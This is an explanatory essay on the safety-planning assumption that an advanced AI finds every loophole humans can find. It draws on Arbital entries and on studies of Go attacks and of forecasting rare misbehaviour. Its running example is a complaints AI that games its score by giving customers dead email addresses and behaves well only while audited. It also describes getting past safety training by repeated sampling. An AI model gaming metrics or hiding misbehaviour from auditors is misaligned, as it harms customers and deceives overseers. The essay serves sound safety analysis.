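# Assuming that a superhuman AI finds every strategy humans can find

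## What does it mean to assume that an AI finds every strategy humans can find?

In AI safety, the assumption that a superhuman AI finds every strategy humans can find is a rule for planning. Designers who follow it expect an advanced AI to find any strategy that people can identify, or a better one, so they don't rely on safety measures that work only if the AI overlooks something. Suppose a company builds an AI to answer customer complaints and scores it by the share of its answers that get no reply within a week. An engineer notices that the AI can also edit customer records. If the AI replaced a customer's email address with a dead one before answering, the customer couldn't reply, and the score would rise without anyone being helped. The engineer thinks "it will never think of that" and leaves the permission in place.

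Under the assumption, the engineer may not count on the AI failing to notice something that a person noticed in an afternoon. The engineer may instead withdraw the permission, change the score, or rely on some other reason to believe that the AI would leave the addresses alone.

Most of the vocabulary for discussing this assumption comes from Arbital, a website that its founders meant as a successor to Wikipedia. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote or edited many of its entries on AI, which are dated 2015 to 2017. The project closed in 2017, and the team behind LessWrong, a discussion forum, later moved the public entries to its own site with MIRI's help, as it explained in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. The entries are working notes, some unfinished, and their examples of what machines can do stop at 2017.

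### Agents, loopholes and rich domains

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions by their expected consequences. Yudkowsky's *Standard agent properties* gives the agent a probabilistic model of the world and preferences that fit a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Real agents have too little computing power to evaluate every possible action, so except in very simple cases they cannot find the best one. Yudkowsky still expects that they may consider ways of gaining rewards or avoiding penalties that the makers of the incentives did not foresee.

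A strategy is any course of action that an agent could take towards its goal, whether or not its designers intended it. A loophole, such as the dead email address, is a strategy that scores well on the agent's stated goal, or passes its stated restrictions, while defeating their purpose. Search is any process that generates and compares strategies. It can happen during training, when a learning procedure tries many behaviours and reinforces the ones that score well, or later, when the running system works out what to do. The engineer's remark is therefore weaker than it sounds, because trial and error during training can turn up the dead address and reinforce its use even if no person or AI has thought of it.

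How many loopholes an AI could find depends on the domain, the class of problems it works on, such as chess or driving. *Rich domain*, another entry in the collection, calls a domain rich if its possible strategies are too many and too irregular for people to find all the best ones, and if its known workings give people no easy way to prove that some outcome is out of reach. The entry places domains on a spectrum that starts with tic-tac-toe as a purely logical game and runs through chess and Go to the human brain, the Internet and the real world. Tic-tac-toe between physical players comes after Go because physical players can cheat. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* gives the example of chess, where a player can also win by annoying the opponent, bribing the referees or switching pieces while nobody is looking.

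Besides being large, a rich domain must be one where more computing power brings better solutions, according to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*. If there is one good answer and every other answer is equally bad, as with guessing a long random password, a cleverer searcher has no partial successes to build on and may do no better than a person. Complaint handling does allow partial successes, and the permission to edit records had already made the domain much larger than the "writing replies" the engineer may have pictured.

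### Instrumental efficiency

Instrumental efficiency is the precise form of this assumption. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent instrumentally efficient, relative to an observer and within a domain, if its strategy always achieves at least as much utility, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of. The counterpart for beliefs is epistemic efficiency, which means that the observer cannot predict in which direction the agent's estimates will err.

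Under that definition, a chess program may be efficient relative to an ordinary player, who will never spot a better move than the program's, but not relative to a grandmaster with hours to study the position. Being efficient at choosing moves doesn't imply being efficient at other ways of winning, such as bribing referees. Strategies are judged by the agent's own goals, so a strategy isn't better just because people would prefer it. The comparison also covers only the options the agent has, so an AI that cannot edit customer records is not inefficient for leaving the addresses alone.

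Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, writes the resulting inference in symbols. Let U be the agent's utility function, and let π₀ be the policy, or overall plan of action, that somebody predicts the agent will follow. Suppose that a person can name another policy, π₁, such that, so far as people can see,

E[U | π₀] < E[U | π₁],

where E[U | π] is the utility that the agent can expect from following π. Then the prediction of π₀ fails by default. It does not follow that the agent will adopt π₁, because there may be a still better policy that nobody has foreseen.

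Arbital's usual illustration is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to create as many paperclips as possible. Suppose somebody claims that it would adopt plan X, but a listener can see a plan Y that would yield more paperclips. The listener should reply that the AI would not adopt X. If it does adopt X, then either Y had a hidden flaw or X was better than it looked.

This is a lot to ask of any agent, and Arbital points out that even large companies fall short of it. Share prices commonly rise when a firm drops a chief executive or a policy that many investors had recognised as a mistake for years. About ten years ago, the same entry described instrumentally efficient agents as unknown outside very limited domains. In the discussion below it, a defender of the concept concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires.

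### How able must an AI be?

Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* lists efficiency as one level on a scale of an AI's ability in a domain relative to its human operators or programmers. It illustrates most of the levels with the history of computer chess.

| Level | Meaning | Example | What people should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing that its operators cannot | Chess in 1966, against a master | No surprising tactics |
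| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker, with some surprising moves | Chess in 1986, against a master | Surprising tactics, but no surprise in overall performance |
| Par-human | Sometimes wins, sometimes loses | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur | It may miss strategies that people see |
| High-human | Matches exceptionally competent people | Chess just before 1996 | It will probably see the strategies that people see |
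| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess in 2006 | It will find some strategies that people do not foresee |
| Efficient | Gains nothing from human advice | Chess around 2016 | It sees every opportunity that people see |
| Strongly superhuman | Far above people, who may not understand how it wins | Go in 2017 was showing the first signs | It may win from a much worse starting position |
| Optimal | Perfect play | Checkers in 2007 | Nothing could do better |

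The word "probably" in the high-human row comes from Arbital. An AI as good as exceptionally competent people could miss a particular loophole, though this is much less likely than for an AI of par-human ability. Arbital treats high-human ability as a slightly weaker substitute for efficiency when predicting whether an AI will see a particular strategy. Only efficiency guarantees that an AI finds every strategy humans can find, because the definition of efficiency includes this.

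An AI can be superhuman, in the ordinary sense of "reliably better than the best humans", without finding every strategy humans can find. It can win every game by being better overall while still missing things that its opponents see. An AI need not reach the levels in the order of the table: in a rich domain, it might play strongly enough to shock human masters and still have odd weak spots, so that it sometimes makes moves those masters can see are wrong. Claiming that a given AI satisfies the assumption therefore requires a further argument, about that AI or about the domain.

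Chess shows how easy it is to confuse the levels. This scale puts programs of 2016 at roughly the efficient level, on the grounds that teams of a human and a computer were starting to lose to computers playing alone (the claim is marked as needing a citation). The entry on efficiency says chess programs had not reached that level, since a person might still find a better move than the program's. Both could be right, because a human partner may add nothing on average, with bad interventions canceling good ones, but still occasionally see a move that the program missed. A finding about averages therefore doesn't show whether the assumption holds, since the assumption covers every strategy that people can identify.

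Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* describes efficiency relative to a single weak observer. A chess program of 1985 might have had a visible quirk, such as moving its queen more often than winning required. By 2015, an ordinary player without a computer's help could find no such quirk in a chess program and had to explain each move by its chance of leading to a win. A safety plan, however, has to account for loopholes that anyone can see, including specialists who look for them.

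### A prediction, a definition and a rule

People who say that an advanced AI "will find" whatever humans can find may mean any of three things, and discussions often shift between them.

The assumption may be a prediction that as capable agents improve, they will come to notice things like the dead email address. This is an empirical claim, so it can be true of some systems but not others, and it can hold for complaint handling before it holds for military planning. The argument that greater ability brings efficiency is an argument for this prediction.

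The assumption may instead follow from a definition. If an AI is efficient relative to all of humanity, then no person can name a strategy that would serve its preferences better than the one it chose. This is true by the definition of "efficient", so we learn nothing from it about any actual machine, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a system that nobody has shown to be efficient. The definition doesn't require the AI to have considered the human's strategy, since an AI that went straight to something better would also qualify. That is why the assumption includes the words "or a better one". The engineer still gains nothing if the AI passes over the dead address for a trick that raises the score further.

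The assumption can also be a rule that planners should act as if the AI will find every strategy humans can find, which is the sense that matters most for safety. Because this is a rule rather than a prediction, it can be wise to follow even if the AI would quite likely miss the loophole, just as a builder designs for a flood that probably won't come in any given year. *Rich domain* comes close to stating the rule. It argues that people working on advanced safety have to assume a smarter intelligence could exploit "the tiniest loophole" in their reasoning about how safe they are, and that they should flag everywhere they rely on the agent having few options. The Omni Test is a related but more demanding check of whether an AI would still be safe if it suddenly knew everything and could do anything.

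If a capable model overlooks an obvious loophole, that is evidence against the prediction, at least for models of that kind. It doesn't affect the definition, because it shows only that the model was not efficient. It may weaken the case for the rule, but how much depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do and whether the next model will miss the same loophole.

### The assumption sets only a floor

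The assumption is that an advanced AI is at least as good as humans at finding strategies. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) discusses agents whose possible strategies people cannot hold in their minds. In a stronger case, the agent also knows facts that people do not, and can use strategies that they would fail to recognise even if they saw them in advance. His example is an eleventh-century householder who wants a cooler house. Running river water over nearby surfaces would make sense to this person, but a sketch of an air conditioner would not, because the facts that explain why it works were still unknown.

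An AI can surprise people without being more capable than they are overall. Yudkowsky notes that a less competent system can search a part of the space of strategies that humans handle badly, and he suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. So a company that closed every loophole its engineers could list would have satisfied the assumption but might still have an unsafe system.

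The assumption concerns strategies that people can already identify, or better ones if there are any. It doesn't require the AI to be omnipotent. Arbital's metaphorical time machine, which sees the result of every possible action and picks the best, could find a 4096-bit encryption key at once, but Arbital warns that no real superintelligence should be credited with such power. *Strong uncontainability* makes a similar point about domains whose rules people know well, such as chemistry, where precise knowledge is some reason to think that certain feats are impossible for any agent, however smart.

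### Finding a strategy and preferring it

An AI can find a strategy and not want to use it. Efficiency is always relative to the agent's own preferences, which may differ from the goal its designers wrote down. Imagine two versions of the complaints system that are equally good at finding strategies, and both have worked out that a dead address would raise the score. One cares only about the score and makes the change. The other leaves the record alone because it wants customers to get help and sees that the change would defeat that purpose.

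The engineer's loophole can do harm only if the AI is able to use it, finds it, and prefers it to the alternatives. Designers can prevent the first condition by withdrawing the permission, and the third by giving the AI different preferences, if they can do that reliably. The assumption rules out only plans that depend on the AI not finding the loophole. Someone who accepts it can still be quite optimistic about preventing the other two conditions.

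The distinction also affects what people can learn by watching an AI. If the complaints system runs for a year without editing an address, its record alone doesn't show whether it missed the loophole or found it and chose not to use it. It may have cared about the customers, or it may have cared only about the score but expected an auditor to notice the edits. In the second case, its behaviour could change once the audits stop.

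## Why would a more capable agent see the loopholes that we see?

When the engineer says that the complaints system "will never think of that", he or she is predicting what an agent will do, and the prediction gets harder to defend as the agent gets more capable. Arbital's paperclip argument addresses such predictions. If we can see a plan Y that beats the predicted plan X, we should expect the agent not to follow X, unless Y has a hidden flaw or X is better than it looks.

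Arbital recommends leaving out these two exceptions in conversation and simply replying that the agent wouldn't follow X. Anybody can say that any Y might have a hidden flaw, so the objection is weak until somebody names the flaw. The short reply also assumes fairly little about the machine, only that it won't miss something that seems obvious to a person after five minutes' thought.

Arbital's discussion of beliefs gives the reason for assuming that a superhuman AI finds every strategy humans can find. Suppose a person expects a superintelligence to overestimate the number of hydrogen atoms in a star by 10%. The superintelligence should be able to follow whatever reasoning led the person to expect the error, and then correct its own estimate. The same goes for strategies. If an engineer can get from "the score counts replies" to "a customer with a dead address can't reply", a better reasoner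 should be able to do the same.

The argument works only if the agent can think of the kinds of things that people think of. According to Arbital, an efficient agent must be able to conceive of any useful strategy that humans can, so it has to search at least as wide a space of strategies as they do. Most doubts about the argument concern this condition.

Any real machine has limits, so even a superhuman AI must overlook some strategies. Yudkowsky agrees that a superintelligence would have limits, but he compares it to a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but is still far too hot for a standard flame-retardant suit to protect anyone. We also can't tell which strategies an AI would overlook just from the fact that it has limits, and the loopholes that people have already found may well be among the easier ones to find.

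### From paperclips to compliance

The safety conclusion follows in a few lines. Let c be the value to the agent of complying, meaning that it does the task in the way its designers intended. Let h be the value to the agent of a loophole that a human has found. Both are expected values by the agent's own preferences, and the agent is able to use the loophole. If s is the strategy that an efficient agent chooses, then s must be worth at least as much to it as the human's loophole. So if h is greater than c,

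E[U | s] ≥ h > c,

and s cannot be compliance. The agent may be using the loophole that the human found, or it may have something better.

Suppose that honest answers leave 70% of customers with no further questions, while the dead-address trick would raise the score to 95%. For a system whose only goal is the score, c is 70 and h is 95. If the system is efficient, it will score at least 95, and the engineer is wrong to expect it to write honest answers and score 70.

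The value c must be the most that the agent could get by complying, which may be more than people think. The system might learn to explain refunds so clearly that 97% of customers had no further questions. It would then choose honest answers over the dead addresses, and the engineer would not need to worry about this loophole. In that case, X would be better than it looked. This could happen, but a planner who counts on it is relying on a strategy that nobody has found yet.

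The value h also has to account for any losses the loophole might cause the agent. If an auditor notices the edits with probability q and shuts the system down with a score of zero, the loophole's expected score is 95 × (1 − q). This beats honest answers only while q is below about 26%. Better auditing could therefore make compliance more attractive even to an AI that knows about the loophole.

If h is less than c, we can't tell whether the agent will comply, because it may have found another loophole, worth more than c, that no person has noticed. A single loophole worth more than c is enough to refute the claim that an efficient agent will comply, but the claim isn't established by finding many that are worth less.

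The derivation also assumes that people's estimates of c and h are correct. When a loophole looks only slightly better than compliance, a small mistake in either estimate could reverse the order. With values of 95 and 70, it would take a large mistake to reverse it.

### The argument needs only the best strategy

The assumption that a superhuman AI finds every strategy humans can find is stronger than this derivation needs. Efficiency requires only that the best strategy the AI finds be at least as good, for the AI, as the best one humans find. An AI that finds every human strategy and picks the best of what it has found will be efficient, but an AI can be efficient without having found most of the human strategies.

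An AI can misbehave without being efficient. Suppose the complaints system never finds the dead-address loophole, but does find that marking complaints as duplicates would raise its score to 80, because duplicates aren't counted. The system is inefficient, because a human knows a way to get 95. It will still abandon honest answers, which score only 70.

Suppose that humans find three loopholes, worth 3, 5 and 8 to the AI, and that the AI finds three, worth 5, 9 and 12. Only the loophole worth 5 is on both lists. The AI has missed two of the human loopholes, but it is still efficient, because its best option is worth 12 and the best human suggestion is worth 8. Whether missing the 8 matters depends on what else the AI can do and how much it gains by complying.

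| Loopholes the AI is able to use | Value of complying | What the AI does | What it would do if it also found the 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 4 | Uses the 12 | Uses the 12 |
| All of them | 13 | Complies | Complies |
| All except the 9 and the 12 | 4 | Uses the 5 | Uses the 8 |
| All except the 9 and the 12 | 6 | Complies | Uses the 8 |

While the 12 is available, the AI's failure to find the 8 makes no difference, because the AI wouldn't use the 8 anyway. The failure matters once the better options are unavailable, either because designers removed them or because the AI is working somewhere that never offered them. In the last row, the AI complies only because it has missed the 8, which people know about. A defender might credit this good behaviour to the AI's preferences or to the removal of the 9 and the 12, but the AI would misbehave as soon as somebody told it about the 8 or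 it found the 8 in another search.

The example also shows when the stronger claim is useful. An AI that is efficient with all its options open may stop being efficient when it loses some of them. Here, with the 9 and the 12 gone, the AI's best loophole is worth 5 and the best human one is worth 8. This couldn't happen if the AI had found every human strategy, because it would also have found any that remained available. So a designer who expects to change what an AI can do, and wants to predict its behavior afterwards, has some reason to ask about every strategy and not only the best.

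These numbers measure what each loophole is worth to the AI, which may be quite different from the harm it does. The loophole worth 12 might be a harmless way to pad the score, and the one worth 8 might involve deleting customers' records. In that case, the defender should care a great deal about whether the AI would find the loophole worth 8 when it couldn't use the one worth 12.

### Does greater ability lead to efficiency?

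The argument so far covers what an efficient agent would do, but a very capable agent may not be efficient, even if it is better than people overall. Large companies can do many things that none of their employees could do alone, yet they fall short of efficiency. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* explains that nobody knows how to combine many people's strategic judgment into an instrumentally efficient whole. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, try to do this for forecasts.

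Share prices are much harder to beat, because a trader who sees that a share is too cheap can make money by buying it, and the buying pushes the price towards the right level. An investor who sees that a company has a bad strategy usually has no way to profit from correcting it, so the mistake can last for years. Ability seems to remove mistakes most reliably when people are rewarded for correcting them. This suggests asking whether an AI's training ever punished the mistake in question, since a system can become extremely good at what it practises while keeping a weakness that practice never exposes.

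KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, misses a danger that amateurs easily learn to see. It learns by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Amateurs can beat the attacker, but it beats KataGo by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones. Human experts can win the same way without a computer's help. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on positions that contain the trap, nine rounds of training an attacker and a defender in turn, and a different type of neural network. Newly trained attackers beat all three, winning 56% of games against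 the May 2024 version of KataGo with a lot of search and 78% against the new network. The nine rounds did make the program harder to beat, and one new attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender searched eight times as much. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never meet an opponent that exploits its mistakes. A machine found the attack first, but people who have learned it can see that KataGo is making a losing move when KataGo cannot, so a program can be far better than any human player without being efficient.

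An agent can fall short of efficiency by a little or a lot. A commenter on Arbital's entry guessed that when Google Maps directions look stupid, there is about a 40% chance that they really are. For an efficient agent, the chance would be close to zero. The paperclip argument gets weaker as this chance rises, because if an agent often passes over better plans that people can see, our seeing a better plan is poor evidence that the agent won't follow the worse one.

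The Go result shows that a very strong system can have a weakness that people can exploit. But a defender can rely on such a weakness only if they know that the AI has it and that it covers the particular loophole. The Go result gives an engineer no reason to think that the complaints system will miss the dead addresses.

### Does the case for concern need efficiency?

In an exchange below Arbital's entry on efficiency, one commenter says that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on the concept. The commenter takes efficiency to mean roughly "smarter in every way", whereas people usually discuss systems that are smarter than humans in some ways. On this view, neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes in kind when a system becomes smarter in every way. The only change at that point is in how hard it is for humans to do anything useful. The commenter therefore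 considers efficiency sufficient for many interesting effects but necessary for almost none of them.

The immediate dispute was over Arbital's argument that corporations aren't superintelligences because they aren't efficient. The commenter thought this missed the point of the comparison. The commenter says that asking how to align an organization with people's values is about as reasonable as asking how to align an AI, and that many solutions for AI would also apply to organizations, even if corporations were efficient. The commenter considers the problem much more important for AI, but for other reasons.

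The commenter also claims that assuming an agent to be smarter in every way "simply makes the safety problem easier". The comment doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that designers could then count on the agent to have the skills that safety needs, such as working out what people meant by an instruction. An uneven system might be clever enough to find the dead addresses but not understand human wishes well enough to see why nobody would want them used. As a first step, the commenter would rather assume something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate.

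In reply, the defender gives four reasons to assume efficiency. The defender considers it extremely plausible, given enough raw cognitive power. It also gives a short answer to people who claim that a very capable AI will pursue a goal by doing X when a human can think of a better way to reach it. Market prices and superhuman game-playing are precedents that people can understand. And efficiency helps to separate the superintelligences that matter from much weaker things, such as corporations, that people are tempted to treat as an equal concern. The defender then concedes that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered".

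The precedents are weaker than the reply suggests. Market prices are a precedent only for beliefs, because a market doesn't choose among strategies. Arbital points out that nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars to set up a market that would directly design a nuclear plant at least as good as any a person could propose. Game-playing is a better match, but Arbital's entry did not count the chess programs of its day as efficient.

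The defender also says that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain isn't relevant, and that if it isn't efficient at chess, it can't even play superhuman chess. This contradicts the same entry's remarks about chess programs, and the Go programs are now a clear counterexample. It also confuses efficiency with superhuman performance, the two properties an engineer most needs to distinguish. A system can be superhuman at its task, and therefore very relevant, and still miss strategies that humans can find.

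The commenter is right about the logic, because a system that misses the best loophole can still find one that it prefers to complying, as in the duplicate-complaints example. But this is little comfort to an engineer who hopes that the AI will overlook something, since showing that an AI is inefficient doesn't show that it is safe. Assuming efficiency is still useful when we argue about a particular loophole, because it lets us go from "a person can see this" to "the AI will do at least this well" without studying the AI's search in detail. Without that assumption, we would need evidence about what that AI is likely to find.

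### An attempted proof

Another comment below the entry tries to close the gap with a proof that superintelligences are efficient at all tasks. Its first premise is that an AI won't knowingly be biased, since it would correct any bias that it knew about. Its second is that superintelligences are by definition better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in their own predictions. Now suppose that a superintelligence makes some error that humans can predict. By the second premise, the superintelligence can predict the error too. By the first, it would already have corrected it. So there can be no such error. (The comment's last line concludes that a superintelligence "cannot be efficient at any task", which is the opposite of what the argument is for and presumably a slip.)

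The second premise is the weak point. An agent can be better than humans at predicting errors without predicting every error that humans can predict. Suppose that a superintelligence has 100 systematic errors. Humans can predict 20 of them, and the superintelligence can predict 90, including 17 of the humans' 20. It corrects all 90. The superintelligence is much better than humans at this task, but humans can predict 3 of the 10 errors that remain.

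The proof works only if the premise means that a superintelligence can predict every error in its own predictions that any human can predict. But this assumes that it's efficient at one task, predicting its own errors, when the proof was supposed to establish that it's efficient at all of them. Someone could define "superintelligent" as better than humans at every task, however narrow, including predicting each of those last three errors, but then the conclusion would be true only by definition.

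The first premise is fairly safe for numerical estimates. A forecaster who knows that her estimates run 10% too high can divide them by 1.1. With strategies, knowing about a weakness may not be enough to remove it. A chess player may know which kind of endgame she plays badly and still be unable to find the right move.

The proof also concerns errors in predictions, whereas a loophole is an action. If an AI with efficient beliefs thought of the dead-address trick, people could not expect to correct its estimate of the trick's value. But it would have to think of the trick first, which it might do because training happened to reinforce the trick, because the running system compared many possible actions, or because the AI read a document in which an engineer had described the problem. The proof doesn't show how likely any of these is.

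## Why plan on the assumption if it may be false?

The engineer can't say how likely the complaints system is to think of the dead addresses, but may be able to decide what to do without knowing. Let c now be the cost of closing the loophole and L the harm if the AI uses it. Let q be the probability that the AI finds the loophole, and a the probability that it would use the loophole once found. Leaving the loophole open has an expected cost of q × a × L, so closing it pays when

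q > c / (a × L).

Suppose that L is $1 million and a is 0.1. Withdrawing the permission to edit records costs $5,000, so the threshold is 5%. One engineer may think that q is 0.3 and another that it is 1, but both should withdraw the permission, so their disagreement about the AI's ability doesn't affect the decision. If withdrawing it meant that staff had to correct every record by hand, c might be $50,000 and the threshold 50%. In that case, the first engineer should keep the permission and the second should withdraw it.

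We can also work out how much a better estimate of q is worth. Suppose a perfect test could reveal whether the AI finds the loophole. In the cheap case, with q at 0.3, the engineer would pay 5 only 30% of the time instead of every time. That averages 1.5, so the test is worth at most 3.5. In the expensive case, with q at 0.4, leaving the loophole open costs 40 on average. With the test, the engineer would pay 50 only 40% of the time, or 20 on average, so the test is worth up to 20. Research on what an AI can find is therefore most useful where loopholes are expensive to close.

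Planning on the assumption means setting q to 1. In the cheap case, this wastes at most 5. Setting q to 0 when the AI is certain to find the loophole loses 100 on average, which is 95 more than closing it. This asymmetry depends on a and L, which are guesses too. If a were 0.01, the cheap case would also have a threshold of 50%. The calculation also assumes that closing the loophole prevents all of the harm. If the AI can switch to a similar trick, it will still do some of the harm, which raises the threshold.

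### Many chances to find it

A working system gets many chances to find a loophole. If each attempt has probability p of finding it, and the attempts are independent, then after N attempts

q = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 0.001, q passes the 5% threshold after 52 attempts and the 50% threshold after 693. It reaches about 63% after 1,000 attempts and over 99% after 5,000. So an engineer who watches a few dozen trial runs and sees nothing wrong has learned little about a system that will answer thousands of complaints a day.

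Real attempts are not fully independent, because the same model makes them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model can never find the strategy, perhaps because nothing in its training led it to treat the address as part of the problem. Then q stays below 80% however many attempts the model makes. That limit is still above both thresholds. If the chance were 60%, however, q would stay below 40%, and no number of attempts would justify paying 50 to close the loophole. KataGo showed this kind of dependence when it kept losing to its attacker even with far more search. Different models may share blind spots too, so running several may add less than the formula suggests.

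The formula also overestimates q if we apply it to an average p. Suppose that half of all loopholes have a p of 0.01 and the other half a p of 0.00001. After 1,000 attempts, the AI would find nearly all of the first half and almost none of the second, or about 50% overall. Applying the formula to the average p, about 0.005, would give over 99%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains a similar pattern in language models that try the same problems repeatedly. On each problem, the chance of having failed every time falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many problems, it falls much more slowly, as a power law, because so many problems have success rates close to zero.

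Asking a safety-trained chatbot the same question many times can draw out harmful answers that a single try misses, though with some models this works for only a minority of questions. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each. When a model gave only one answer, choosing the most probable next word at each step, it answered between 0.3% and 16.6% of the questions harmfully, depending on the model. After 10,000 random samples, Llama-3.2-1B had given at least one harmful answer to 99.5% of the questions and Llama-3.1-8B to 74%, but Olmo-3-7B had done so for only 17.9%.

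An automatic judge scored these answers, and at this scale even its rare mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of the questions would appear to have a harmful answer for that reason alone. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than this, at least on Olmo's answers. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a value of p measured on one wording may be badly wrong for another.

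### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see in tests

When a loophole is hard to close, a developer may want to measure q instead of assuming the worst. But a test with a thousand inputs will probably miss a behaviour that only one input in a million provokes. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to forecast such behaviour from small tests. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model will show the unwanted behaviour, which can be informative even if the behaviour never appears during the test. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries, and extend the trend to larger numbers of queries.

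Each query has some probability of making the model misbehave. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n, −log Q(n) shrinks as a power of n. Suppose that −log Q(n), using natural logarithms, is 8 for n = 100 and 4 for n = 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n halves it, so the forecast for n = 100,000 is 1. These three values correspond to probabilities of about 0.03%, 1.8% and 37%. So even if no query in a test of 1,000 made the model misbehave more than about 2% of the time, the method would predict that a deployment of 100,000 queries will contain one that makes it misbehave more than a third of the time. In practice, Jones and colleagues estimate the trend from the ten highest probabilities in the test.

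The researchers tested this on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. Using at most 1,000 of these queries, the researchers forecast the highest probability of a particular harmful answer across 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. For four Claude models, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

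However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of thousands on average to produce that figure. The method did better at forecasting whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Its predicted probabilities there were off by 0.05 on average. Jones and colleagues point out that these answers may not reflect what a model does in more open situations.

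The method relies on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the queries in deployment. Even then, a small test may contain none of the rare inputs that matter most. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the same forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. The paper shows that this can happen when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test lacks. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompts, but a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred.

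No forecaster can do much about this if the common inputs carry little information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the models so that the forecast would fit them better, which cut the squared error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. But this training needs examples of the rare inputs, and a developer who has overlooked a whole class of loopholes won't have them.

OpenAI forecasts some behaviour more directly, by replaying past conversations with a new model before release. Its *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that, in a study of GPT-5.4, this correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, among kinds of behaviour whose rates changed by at least half. But such simulations become uninformative once the behaviour is rare enough, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues point out in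 *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). Their own method steers a search towards increasingly bad behaviour and tracks how improbable each step was. They warn that the resulting probabilities apply to an artificial set of prompts and do not estimate how often the behaviour would occur in use.

These forecasts concern how often a model misbehaves on inputs that somebody else supplies. An AI that compares strategies to raise its score doesn't pick them at random, and may go straight to a loophole that random inputs would almost never reach. So a low forecast is weak evidence about q for such an AI.

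### The Omni Test

The threshold calculation includes an estimate of the AI's ignorance, but Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* recommends that designers not rely on that ignorance at all. An AI passes the Omni Test if it would remain aligned, avoid catastrophe or fail safely even with unlimited knowledge and power. Under the test, designers of an AI meant to act in the real world should treat any predicted failure as a bug, even if the AI will never have such power.

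Suppose NASA discovered that a certain alignment of four planets would crash its code and make a rocket's engines explode. Its engineers would fix the code even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, because the crash would show that the program handles some general case wrongly. Similarly, a complaints system designed only to maximize its score would, with unlimited power, use whatever means worked best to stop every customer from replying. Withdrawing its permission to edit records would close one loophole, but the system would still be designed only to maximize its score.

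Arbital concludes that guesses about what an AI cannot learn or do should never be "load-bearing premises" of its safety. In one design that breaks this rule, programmers watch for unexpected gains in the AI's power and press a pause button if they see one. This is safe only if no gain comes faster than people can react. Arbital instead recommends an AI that detects its own new abilities and pauses until a programmer has approved their use. Likewise, it is better to list the plans that an AI may follow than the ones it may not, because options that nobody foresaw then stay off limits until somebody approves them. Arbital also counts it as a bug if an AI searches for a way past a security measure, even if its designers are confident that it will find nothing.

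Estimates of an AI's limits are still useful for a second line of defence. Designers first assume that every barrier will fail, and build an AI that does no harm whatever it learns or becomes able to do. They then assume that this has failed, and add barriers that should hold against an AI with realistic powers. For example, they might design an AI that doesn't want unapproved channels to the outside world, then put its hardware in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case it does. In the threshold calculation, the first line of defence lowers a, and the second matters if a is higher than expected.

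The NASA example supports the argument less than it seems to, because planets do eventually line up but no AI will ever be omnipotent. The argument also depends on the claim that a design that fails in the impossible case has a flaw that could cause trouble in a possible one. This claim is convincing for the complaints system, because dead addresses are a possible case where the flaw causes trouble, but it is less obviously true of every design that fails the test. The advice to write different code also suits a hand-written program better than a trained model, whose makers can influence its preferences but don't write them in code.

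A commenter on the entry questions whether an AI system with many parts must stay safe if one part becomes omniscient and the others don't. The commenter thinks that level of safety would be nice to have but ambitious, and doubts that it matters much, because large gaps in ability are unlikely to develop unnoticed. The value of designing for such gaps therefore depends on how likely they are. The commenter also doesn't accept that a design which fails for a large enough gap is suspect for smaller ones, when people can state fairly precisely how small the gap must be.

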